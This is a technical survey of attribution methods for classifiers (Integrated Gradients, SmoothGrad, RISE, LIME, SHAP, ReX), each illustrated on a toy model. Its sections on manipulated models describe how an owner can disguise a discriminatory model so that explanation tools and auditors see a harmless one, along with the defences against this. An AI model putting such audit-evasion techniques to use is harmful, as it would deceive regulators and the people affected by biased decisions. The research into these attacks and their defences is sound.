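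Averaging over several paths also satisfies all these axioms. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing gains, averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their actual values. In the three-input model, it gives a and b half each, whereas Integrated Gradients gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that in later proofs, several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but each set fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The axioms are good reasons to reject some tools, but they don't establish that 2/3 and 1/3 is the only correct answer.

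### What the owner has to supply

Chockler and colleagues classify Integrated Gradients as grey-box because it needs gradients but not access to the model's layers. The model's owner must supply a gradient for every point on the path. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the gradients at 50 points contain about 7.5 million numbers. The owner could also do the averaging privately and return only the attributions. A user who gets only the model's scores can estimate the same quantities from queries, but this takes more computation.

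Even the owner of a quantum machine learning model has trouble reading its layers. The model runs as a circuit on a quantum computer, and measuring the computer's state partway through a run collapses it, which spoils the rest of the computation. *HATTRIQ* (DiBrita, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Integrated Gradients, which doesn't need to read the hidden state as a tool like Grad-CAM would.

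An ordinary backward pass is also unavailable, because it needs stored values from the middle of the computation. DiBrita and colleagues instead build a separate circuit for each gradient entry. The entry equals 4P − 2, where P is the probability that an extra quantum bit in the circuit reads 0. Estimating P takes many runs, and a model with many inputs needs many circuits, although the researchers propose computing several entries at once on future machines with less noise. The circuit contains the model's own operations, so whoever runs it must have the model. Having the model gives them access to the gradient but no practical access to the internal states.

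### The choice of baseline

The attributions depend on the baseline, and critics object that the choice is often arbitrary. The effect is easy to see in the three-input model when the input stays at a = b = c = 1:

| Baseline (a, b, c) | Score at the baseline | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Attribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
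| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel, so the black spots of a ladybug could never receive any credit. A white baseline would have the same problem with white objects.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because a photograph of a microscope could be altered very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. The altered photograph would be a bad baseline for explaining "elephant", since the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, so the advice does not determine a single baseline.

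Even an all-zero baseline may not represent absence to the model. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) tested explanation tools on networks whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew which atoms of a molecule each network used. One network detected fluorine together with a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, and it happened to represent oxygen internally as a row of zeros. Replacing the oxygen's input values with zeros did not change that representation, so Integrated Gradients gave the oxygen no credit, although the network needed it to recognise the pattern.

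One reply is to use many baselines. GradientSHAP draws a baseline r at random from a chosen collection, picks a random point on the line from r to the input, and averages over many draws. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, give the formula as

GradientSHAP_i = average over r and α of (x_i − r_i) × ∂S/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at r + α(x − r).

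The attributions then add up to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines. If the three baselines in the table are equally likely, the attributions are about 0.32 for a, 0.18 for b and 0 for c. They add up to 0.5, which is the input's score of 1 minus the baselines' average of 0.5. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but the user has to choose the collection of baselines. Mei and Lin note that, despite the method's name, the result does not generally equal the exact Shapley value.

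In some uses, the question determines the baseline. Mei and Lin, who work at JPMorgan Chase, consider a bank that wants to know why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's. Last year's inputs are the natural baseline, but the method's other requirements are hard to meet. The two runs may cover different loans, and there is nothing meaningful halfway between one loan and another. Many risk models also sort quantities such as balances into bands, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. And the bank's production systems may not expose derivatives.

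Cui and Fan use a version of Integrated Gradients that sets the baseline for the whole model from the input end, and they judge it by its attribution error instead of the usual test scores. Those scores also have a baseline problem. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) warn that tests which remove pixels must replace them with something, and may favour tools that use the same replacement. It is sensible to state the baseline with every map, and to repeat the calculation with a second baseline when the result matters.

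### Noise in the gradient and along the path

Plain gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad (2017) makes them smoother by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the gradients:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) × Σ ∂S/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x + ε_j for j = 1, …, n.

Each ε_j is a new set of random values, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. In the three-input model, the gradient at a = b = 0.35 is zero because the score has just levelled off. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would move about 41% of the copies back to where the gradient is (2, 1, 0), so SmoothGrad would give about (0.82, 0.41, 0). At a = b = 1, the same noise would almost never reach that region, and the map would stay blank. SmoothGrad therefore does not reliably fix saturation, though users can combine it with Integrated Gradients by adding noise to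 the image before applying Integrated Gradients.

The dots may also accurately describe the model. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that they partly reflect the network's reliance on very fine detail. Units that replace negative totals with zero have an abrupt change in slope at that point, which makes the network's gradients vary sharply from pixel to pixel. Averaging over noisy copies in effect explains a smoother substitute for the model, so the map is easier to read but less faithful to the original.

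Their alternative is to change the network before training. They rounded off the corner in each unit's activation function, which made the plain gradients smoother on several image collections. This helps a developer who is about to train a model, but not an outsider who has to explain a finished one.

Integrated Gradients can also pick up misleading gradients between the baseline and the input. The hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues are useful here because any error must come from the explanation tool. Each of the 14 main networks detects one pattern of atoms, and the researchers measured how often a tool ranked an atom in the pattern above an atom outside it. Random ranking would score 0.5.

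When the networks' output levelled off at 1, the plain gradient scored exactly 0.5 on average and Integrated Gradients scored 0.999. With a form of output that did not level off, both methods scored about 0.97. This is strong evidence that following a path solves the saturation problem, at least in networks of this design.

The few remaining errors came from the path. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the pattern had no effect on the final output, yet it received more credit than some atoms in the pattern. Partway along the path, when all the atoms' values were scaled down and the output was near its threshold, the carbon briefly affected the output, and Integrated Gradients included those gradients in its sum. For one of the 14 patterns, about 15% of the explanations contained errors.

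Matuszek and colleagues then built a network that makes the problem worse. It detects the same pattern as one of their original networks and gives the same answers for real molecules, but several extra layers pass along redundant signals from neighbouring atoms. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for every molecule tested on the original network, but for only 7.6% of them on the altered one. This does not violate implementation invariance, which covers only networks that agree on every possible input. These two differ on the scaled-down molecules along the path. How often such errors occur in trained networks remains an open question.

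### Models altered to mislead

The same gap between real inputs and possible inputs lets an owner disguise a model on purpose. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that discriminates against women. Before its conversion to a probability, the bank's loan score is

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), makes the discrimination plain. The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds this term to the score:

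1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes).

The new term is zero for every real applicant, so it changes no decisions. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

Completeness does not prevent the trick. For a man with an income of 1 in the model's units and a baseline of all zeros, Integrated Gradients would give 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. These add up to 1, the change in the score. A user who knew that taxes depend on income could add the last two attributions and recover income's true share of 0.1. The relations between pixels in a photograph are far too complicated for anyone to do this by eye.

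Anders and colleagues prove a more general result for the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and one form of LRP. Real data usually lie on a thin sheet within the space of possible inputs. Training determines how the score changes along the sheet but leaves its slope in all other directions free. An owner can therefore choose almost any explanation and find a model that produces one close to it, with every output on the data unchanged.

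The experiments also cover Integrated Gradients, which the theorem does not. The researchers retrained image classifiers to keep their outputs but produce heat maps shaped like the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points, and a single altered model produced misleading heat maps with the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients. LRP was vulnerable too, so switching to a tool that reads the layers does not by itself protect a user.

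Someone who controls only the input can cause similar trouble. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to a photograph. The changes left the network's output about the same but turned the heat map into the words "this explanation was manipulated".

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points away from the sheet of real data. In the loan example, the undisguised and disguised models then give identical explanations. When the researchers trained image models specifically to defeat this defence, the corrected maps were much harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. But the sheet is hard to estimate. For the small photographs in CIFAR10, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the researchers expect larger collections such as ImageNet to be challenging. The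 estimate also requires many examples of real data, which an outsider who receives only gradients may not have.

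## Tools that need only class scores: RISE, LIME and SHAP

A person who can only send inputs to a model and read its scores can still find out which parts of an input mattered. Tools do this by hiding parts of the input, querying the model with what remains, and relating the change in the score to the parts hidden. They work on any model that returns a score, such as a neural network or a decision tree. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation tools, not all of them black-box, as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to watch, and how to summarise the results for each feature.

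The summary is hard because parts of an input can work together, and there are too many combinations to try. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, call this combinatorial explosion the main challenge for such tools. A photograph divided into 49 regions has 2⁴⁹ possible masks, about 563 trillion, so every practical tool tries only a small selection of them.

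The three-input model, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b), has only eight masks, so a tool can try them all. If a visible input keeps its value of 1 and a hidden input becomes 0, the queries return these scores:

| Inputs kept | None | c | a | b | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest tool, occlusion, hides one region of the image at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the label changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on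 the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Querying the model can therefore correct an impression someone might get from looking at a single layer.

Occlusion fails when one part of the input can substitute for another. In the three-input model, hiding either a or b leaves the other to produce the full score, and hiding c has no effect, so all three attributions are zero. The gradient is also zero here, but for a different reason. Occlusion makes large changes, but only one at a time.

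The problem also occurs in trained models. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero attributions to correlated features that matter a great deal together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested a procedure that removed words one by one from product reviews. It did poorly at finding the words that decision trees relied on, because changing one word often did not change the prediction.

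### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, in random combinations. For a photograph 224 pixels on a side, their procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values so that the mask has soft edges.
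3. Cut a 224-by-224 piece from a random position in the enlarged grid.
4. Multiply the photograph by this mask, pixel by pixel. Pixels where the mask is 0 go dark, and those with values in between become dimmer.
5. Query the model with the result and record the score of the class in question.
6. Repeat with new masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score.

The value of pixel p in the heat map is

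R(p) ≈ (1 / (0.5 × N)) × Σ S(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(p), with the sum running over i = 1, …, N.

Here I is the image, M_i is the i-th mask, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and 0.5 is the average value of a mask. R(p) estimates the average score over all masks that keep pixel p. The researchers experimented to choose the number of masks, and used 4,000 for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper network. The queries don't depend on each other's results, so a user with enough computing power can run them in parallel.

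Enlarging a small grid to make each mask keeps neighbouring pixels together. If a tool hid pixels independently, the speckled image could make the score vary erratically, and a good estimate would need many more masks. The random shift in step 3 stops the map from following one fixed set of cells. The coarse masks limit the detail in the map.

Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to find out why ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep. They also applied RISE to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the score, and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption.

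### Why only differences in a RISE map carry meaning

In the three-input model, every mask that keeps *a* or *b* scores 1. The four masks that keep *c* score 0, 1, 1 and 1. RISE therefore gives *a* and *b* a value of 1 and *c* a value of 0.75, even though *c* has no effect.

An irrelevant input gets the average score over all the masks, because keeping it visible doesn't affect the score. That average depends on how well the model classifies a particular image when regions are hidden. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports values from 0.016 to 0.023 in one RISE map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another. The least important pixel in the second map has a value 16 times that of the most important pixel in the first. A user can compare pixels within one map, but no value separates pixels that matter from pixels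 that don't. If software stretches the colours to fill the range, a nearly flat map can appear to show large differences.

The same researchers correct this by subtracting the average score over the masks that hide a pixel from the average over the masks that keep it. In the three-input model, a has averages of 1 and 0.5, so its corrected value is 0.5, as is b's. For c, both averages are 0.75, so the corrected value is 0. A negative value now means that the pixel lowers the score. The correction needs no further queries because it only reweights the masks the tool has already tried. With a random sample of masks, an irrelevant pixel gets a value near zero but not exactly zero.

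### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests of a heat map that do not require people to judge it. The usual test compares the map with boxes that people have drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that if a classifier used the road to recognise a car, a correct map would score badly on this test for marking the road.

The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in order of importance, a batch at a time, by setting them to a constant value. After each batch it records the model's probability for the class. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good, since removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high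 score is good.

The insertion and deletion tests fill the missing areas differently because each fill has side effects. Restoring an oval patch to a plain canvas might produce a picture that the classifier labels "balloon". The researchers used blur for insertion because it avoids such sharp outlines. In the deletion test, blurring would remove too little, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings.

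In the three-input model, with straight lines between the recorded scores, three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking, most important first | Scores during deletion | Deletion score | Scores during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| b, a, c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| c, a, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

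Both tests give a worse score to the ranking that puts c first. But they use only the order of the attributions, not their size, so RISE's misleading 0.75 for c doesn't worsen its scores. The tests also can't show whether the equal credit RISE gives a and b is better than the 2/3 and 1/3 that Integrated Gradients gives them. Researchers also dispute whether a low deletion score indicates a good explanation.

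### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, replaces the model with a weighted sum that behaves similarly around one input. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Use a separate segmentation program to divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
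3. Query the model for the class score of each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Select a limited number of superpixels, such as ten, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the scores from which superpixels are visible. The fit minimises the squared errors, with each error multiplied by its copy's weight.

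Each superpixel's slope in the fitted sum is its attribution. In principle, step 3 can use a yes/no indicator of the label instead of the score, which makes LIME similar to the tools that need only the label.

A fit to all eight masks of the three-input model, with equal weights and no limit on the number of inputs, gives slopes of 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. If each hidden input halves a mask's weight, the slopes for a and b fall to 1/3, and if each divides the weight by ten, they fall to 1/11. As the weighting concentrates on copies close to the original, these slopes approach zero, the value occlusion gives both inputs. The choice of width σ therefore affects the explanation, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticise LIME for making it heuristically.

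LIME has nevertheless done well in tests where the right answer was known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the 20 training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to recognise snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, though seeing the same pictures a second time may also have helped some students.

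### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP is a family of tools that estimate Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee built its black-box member, KernelSHAP, on LIME's linear fit. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could appear (*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, 2016). In the three-input model, a and b each get half the credit because whichever of the two appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and each comes before the other in half of the orders.

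The usual formula groups the orders by which inputs are already present. For M inputs,

φ_i = Σ [ |T|! × (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ S(T with i) − S(T) ],

where T runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |T| is the number of inputs in T, and S(T) is the score when only those inputs are visible. Computing this exactly takes 2^M scores.

Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit gives the same answer if a mask that keeps k of the M inputs has the weight

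(M − 1) / ( C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ),

where C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep k inputs. With ten inputs, a mask that keeps one or hides one has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily as the tool hides more, but these are lowest in the middle and high at both ends. A mask that shows almost nothing reveals what one input can do alone, and a mask that shows almost everything reveals what the others cannot do without it.

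The formula gives an infinite weight to the masks that keep everything or nothing. In practice, the software makes the fitted sum match the model's score exactly for those two masks, so the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. LIME's equally weighted fit doesn't have to match either score. In the three-input model, its constant term is 0.25, so it predicts a score of 1.25 for the full input, while the model's score is 1.

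The argument for Shapley values, like the one for Integrated Gradients, rests on axioms. The attributions must add up correctly, and inputs that are already absent must get none. The attributions must also satisfy *consistency*: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee show that among tools that explain a score as a sum of one term per visible input, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

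Covert and colleagues show how closely the tools are related by changing only the weights in a linear fit:

| Masks and weights in the fit | What the slopes measure | a, b, c in the three-input model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full input and masks that hide one input | Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 |
| All masks, equal weights | Banzhaf value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All masks, KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

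The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, is the difference between the average score with an input and the average score without it. The corrected version of RISE estimates the same quantity when it keeps each region half the time. The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree here but not in general. If c could also produce the full score by itself, each of the three inputs would have a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values would add up to only 0.75. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it divides the whole score among the inputs, but they accept that the better choice can depend on the use.

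None of these calculations reveals that a has twice the weight of b in the model's formula, because each mask switches an input fully on or off, and a and b are interchangeable at those settings. Integrated Gradients assigns more credit to a than to b because it also uses the input values in between.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A common objection is that these tools test the model on unrealistic inputs. Few classifiers have trained on photographs with grey patches, so a drop in the score might be caused by the patch itself rather than the loss of what it covers. Tabular data has the same problem. KernelSHAP usually replaces hidden features with values from other records without checking that they fit the visible ones, so it could produce an applicant aged 22 with 30 years of employment.

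Chockler and colleagues argue that an image with a covered region is still a valid image, because objects in real photographs often stand behind other things and covering one pixel does not change the others. This is a good reason to let masks hide pixels independently of what surrounds them, but it does not guarantee that a particular classifier handles a dark or grey patch sensibly.

Another reply is to fill the gaps more realistically. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the model's output over plausible values of the hidden features, given the visible ones. They show that several other methods approximate this, including training a separate model to reproduce the original's outputs when some features are missing. They are more critical of blurring, because a blurred region still depends on the pixels the tool was supposed to remove.

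Realistic filling requires a lot of data and changes what the tool measures. Suppose that c always equals a in real records. If a tool keeps only c, realistic filling restores a as well, and the score rises. The tool then credits c, even though the formula never uses it. This result may be right for someone who wants to know what information c carries, but it is wrong for someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

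### Segments and random samples

LIME cannot mark anything smaller than a superpixel. Chockler and colleagues point out that it never refines the initial segmentation, so patches that are too large bring irrelevant pixels into the explanation. Hatakeyama and colleagues note that segmenting the same photograph differently can change the explanation. RISE needs no segmentation, but its maps can contain background noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues noticed especially in pictures with objects of varying sizes.

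Some features of an image do not correspond to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Showing or hiding superpixels cannot reveal that the tint matters. Hatakeyama and colleagues reduce this limitation with MC-RISE, which covers regions with several colours and makes one map per colour. For a stop sign, it showed that the model relied on the red around the edge much more than on other colours.

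The random choice of masks also makes results vary from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting its explanations, and *MUPAX* (Dentamaro, Franchini and colleagues, 2025) lists instability between runs among LIME's known faults. For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues report that the average insertion score on ResNet50 varied by only about 0.0006 over three runs. However, an average over many images can be that steady even when individual maps change.

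The random error in an average usually shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many. DLIME, a variant of LIME, removes the variation between runs by choosing its altered copies with a fixed rule. Fixing the random numbers in ordinary LIME would also make every run agree, but wouldn't make the explanation more accurate. Dentamaro and colleagues describe MUPAX as deterministic, but it draws masks at random, keeps those with the lowest errors and averages them. The average is guaranteed to converge as the number of masks grows without limit, as RISE's average is too.

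A tool with no randomness gives the same explanation for the same input on every run, but it can still give very different explanations for similar inputs. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a measure of this sensitivity: the largest ratio, among inputs near the original, of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. Repeating a run with new masks, and for LIME also with a second segmentation, is a simple way to see which parts of a map are reliable.

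### A biased model that looks fair

If a model can recognise the altered inputs, its owner can use them to deceive the tool. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine an owner who wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let regulators query it. The owner combines three parts:

- a biased model, which makes the real decisions;
- a harmless model, which uses only features unrelated to race or gender;
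- a detector, which the owner trains to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME or SHAP would send.

The system returns the biased model's answer when the detector judges a record to be real, and the harmless model's answer otherwise. Since LIME and SHAP rely heavily on altered records, they mostly explain the harmless model.

The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 defendants from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, on crime statistics for 1,994 US communities, and on 1,000 German credit applications. The biased model used nothing but race in the first two cases and nothing but gender in the third. With a harmless model that used one feature, the results on records held back for testing were:

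| Data | LIME: explanations in which the attack succeeded | LIME: decisions that matched the biased model | SHAP: explanations in which the attack succeeded | SHAP: decisions that matched the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack succeeded if it moved the top ranking from race or gender to another feature. For one defendant, LIME's slope for race went from −0.42 to 0, while an irrelevant feature's slope went from 0 to 0.42.

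SHAP was harder to fool. Its attributions must add up to the difference between the score and an average score, so it tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of the COMPAS explanations and 71% of those for the community data. On the community data, the system built to fool SHAP also disagreed with the biased model on a quarter of real records, so the owner would have lost much of the intended discrimination.

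The attack worked equally well over a wide range of LIME's width setting σ. However, systems built to fool LIME were ineffective against SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor who runs more than one tool, and does not announce which, is therefore harder for the owner to fool.

A more basic defence is to make the altered records hard to recognise. When Slack and colleagues weakened the detector until it could not tell real records from altered ones, both tools again ranked race first. Filling in the altered records with realistic values should have a similar effect, though an auditor needs enough real data to do it well. *SHLIME* (2025) also proposes a defence and compares its results with those of Slack and colleagues on COMPAS.

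Like the disguised loan model of Anders and colleagues, the system is meant to behave differently only on inputs that no real applicant would have, so the discrimination remains visible in its decisions about real applicants. An auditor with a sample of real records could submit them unaltered and compare the outcomes by race or gender, without using an explanation tool.

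## Tools that need only the predicted label

In their usual form, RISE and LIME need a class score for every altered image. A proprietary system may return only its top-1 class, so a tool that explains it has to work from labels alone.

Most changes in a model's score leave the label unchanged. In the three-input model, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b), the label changes only where 2a + b crosses 0.5, so a tool can't rate an input by changing it slightly and watching the output. It can still hide large parts of the input and check whether the label changes. RISE could count these outcomes as 1 and 0, but if a photograph's label stayed the same under almost every mask, the map would be nearly flat. Yes-or-no results are better suited to finding which parts of the input are enough to keep the label.

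### Sufficient pixel sets and responsibility

Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when all the other pixels are set to a fixed masking value, such as 0. "Minimal" means that no smaller set within it also keeps the label, though a separate set elsewhere in the image may be smaller.

In the three-input model, take the input a = b = c = 1 and a masking value of 0. Showing only a or only b gives "yes", while showing only c gives "no". The explanations are therefore {a} and {b}. The set {a, b} also keeps the label, but it is not minimal.

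The same researchers measure a pixel's importance by its responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains the pixel),

or 0 if no explanation contains it. The responsibilities of a, b and c are (1, 1, 0). They are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to the score.

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* uses an older definition, in which responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one alters the output. Removing a changes the output only if b is also removed, so k is 1 and a gets 1/2, as does b. If the model required both a and b for a "yes", the older definition would give each of them 1 and the newer one would give each 1/2. The newer definition gives high values to inputs that can produce the label with little help,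 while the older one gives them to inputs whose removal would change the label. Chockler and colleagues' printed pseudocode still contains the older formula, although their worked example follows the newer definition.

### Why an exact search is out of reach

One query shows whether a set of pixels is sufficient. Showing that it is minimal is much harder, because a smaller subset might also be sufficient, and a set of n pixels has 2ⁿ subsets.

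The check is difficult because adding pixels to part of an image can change the label a classifier gives it. Removing each pixel in turn to see whether the label changes is therefore not enough. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show part of a photograph that a classifier labels "ladybug", as it does the whole photograph. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt".

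Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. No known method does this quickly in every case, so practical tools look for sets that are sufficient and approximately minimal.

### How ReX finds a sufficient set

ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built, works as follows with its default settings:

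1. Divide the image at random into four rectangular parts.
2. Query the model with every combination of visible parts, setting the others to the masking value. There are 15 combinations with at least one part visible, but one is the whole image, so this takes 14 new queries.
3. Give each part a responsibility based on the combinations that keep the label. If parts 1 and 3 keep it only when both are visible, each gets 1/2 and the other two get 0.
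4. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label and divide its parts into four again. If two parts are needed together, keep one fully visible while dividing the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
6. Spread each part's responsibility evenly over its pixels.
7. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results.
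8. Start from a fully masked image and add pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

A single start can mislead. If the important area is in the middle of the image, for instance, all four parts may be equally necessary, and the search stops at once. Averaging over different starts reduces this problem. For the photograph of a bus with a person in front, one start gave only a crude map. With more starts, peaks appeared on both sides of the person, and after 100 starts, the area around the rear tyre dominated the map.

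The method assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important parts. Chockler and colleagues concede that this assumption could fail, especially for images altered to fool a classifier, but they did not see it fail in practice. The final set of pixels always keeps the label, since the method checks it against the model, but it may include a few unnecessary pixels.

Chockler and colleagues also prove that ReX makes at most a constant multiple of 2^s nN queries, where s is the number of parts in each division, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of random starts. The 2^s counts the combinations at one division (16 when s is 4), and the number of divisions is at most proportional to n because a part cannot be smaller than a pixel. Since s and N are fixed settings, doubling the number of pixels doubles the bound, whereas it would square the number of sets to check in an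 exhaustive search.

For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the product is about 16 million, but a typical search should need far fewer queries. If every division produced equal quarters and one of them kept the label, seven divisions would reach parts of fewer than 10 pixels, and 20 starts would take about 2,000 queries. Step 8 then adds at most one query for each pixel in the final set.

### Several explanations for one label

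In the three-input model, ReX would return {a} or {b}, depending on which it ranked first, and the user would not learn that the other also suffices. Photographs often have several explanations too. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX to look for up to ten non-overlapping sets. On the ResNet50 classifier, the extended tool found at least two for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. When each set also had to reach 90% of the model's original confidence, the share fell to 48%. That stricter test needs scores, so a user who receives only labels cannot apply it.

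A second explanation can reveal a fault that is not visible in the first. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the sufficient sets included part of the racket. A third showed part of the player's shorts, and the model gave it the same label with slightly higher confidence.

No tool is guaranteed to list every explanation, because there may be too many. If a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green, an entirely green image of just ten pixels has 252 explanations, one for every choice of five pixels.

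Kelly and Chockler also define necessary sets, which change the label when they are hidden. In the three-input model, {a} is sufficient but not necessary, because b keeps the label when a is hidden. The smallest necessary set, {a, b}, is also what they call a complete explanation, a set that is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set that is both. Labels are enough to test all these properties. In one photograph, hiding the complete explanation for "colobus monkey", which covered the muzzle, changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The rest of the picture was apparently enough to identify a monkey but not the right species.

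### What the masking value decides

Whether a set of pixels is sufficient depends on the value used to mask the others. If the masking value in the three-input model were 0.25 instead of 0, the fully masked input would score 0.75 and get the label "yes". The explanation would then be the empty set, because the model would give that label without any of the original input.

By default, ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the model's standard preprocessing, so they may not be black. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that almost every masked image is unlike the model's training data. They used ReX on 15 classifiers and found that the average sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNext model to 25% for one Inception model. They suggest that the size partly reflects how well a model handles masked images. A small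 set therefore does not prove that the model relies on only a small part of an ordinary photograph.

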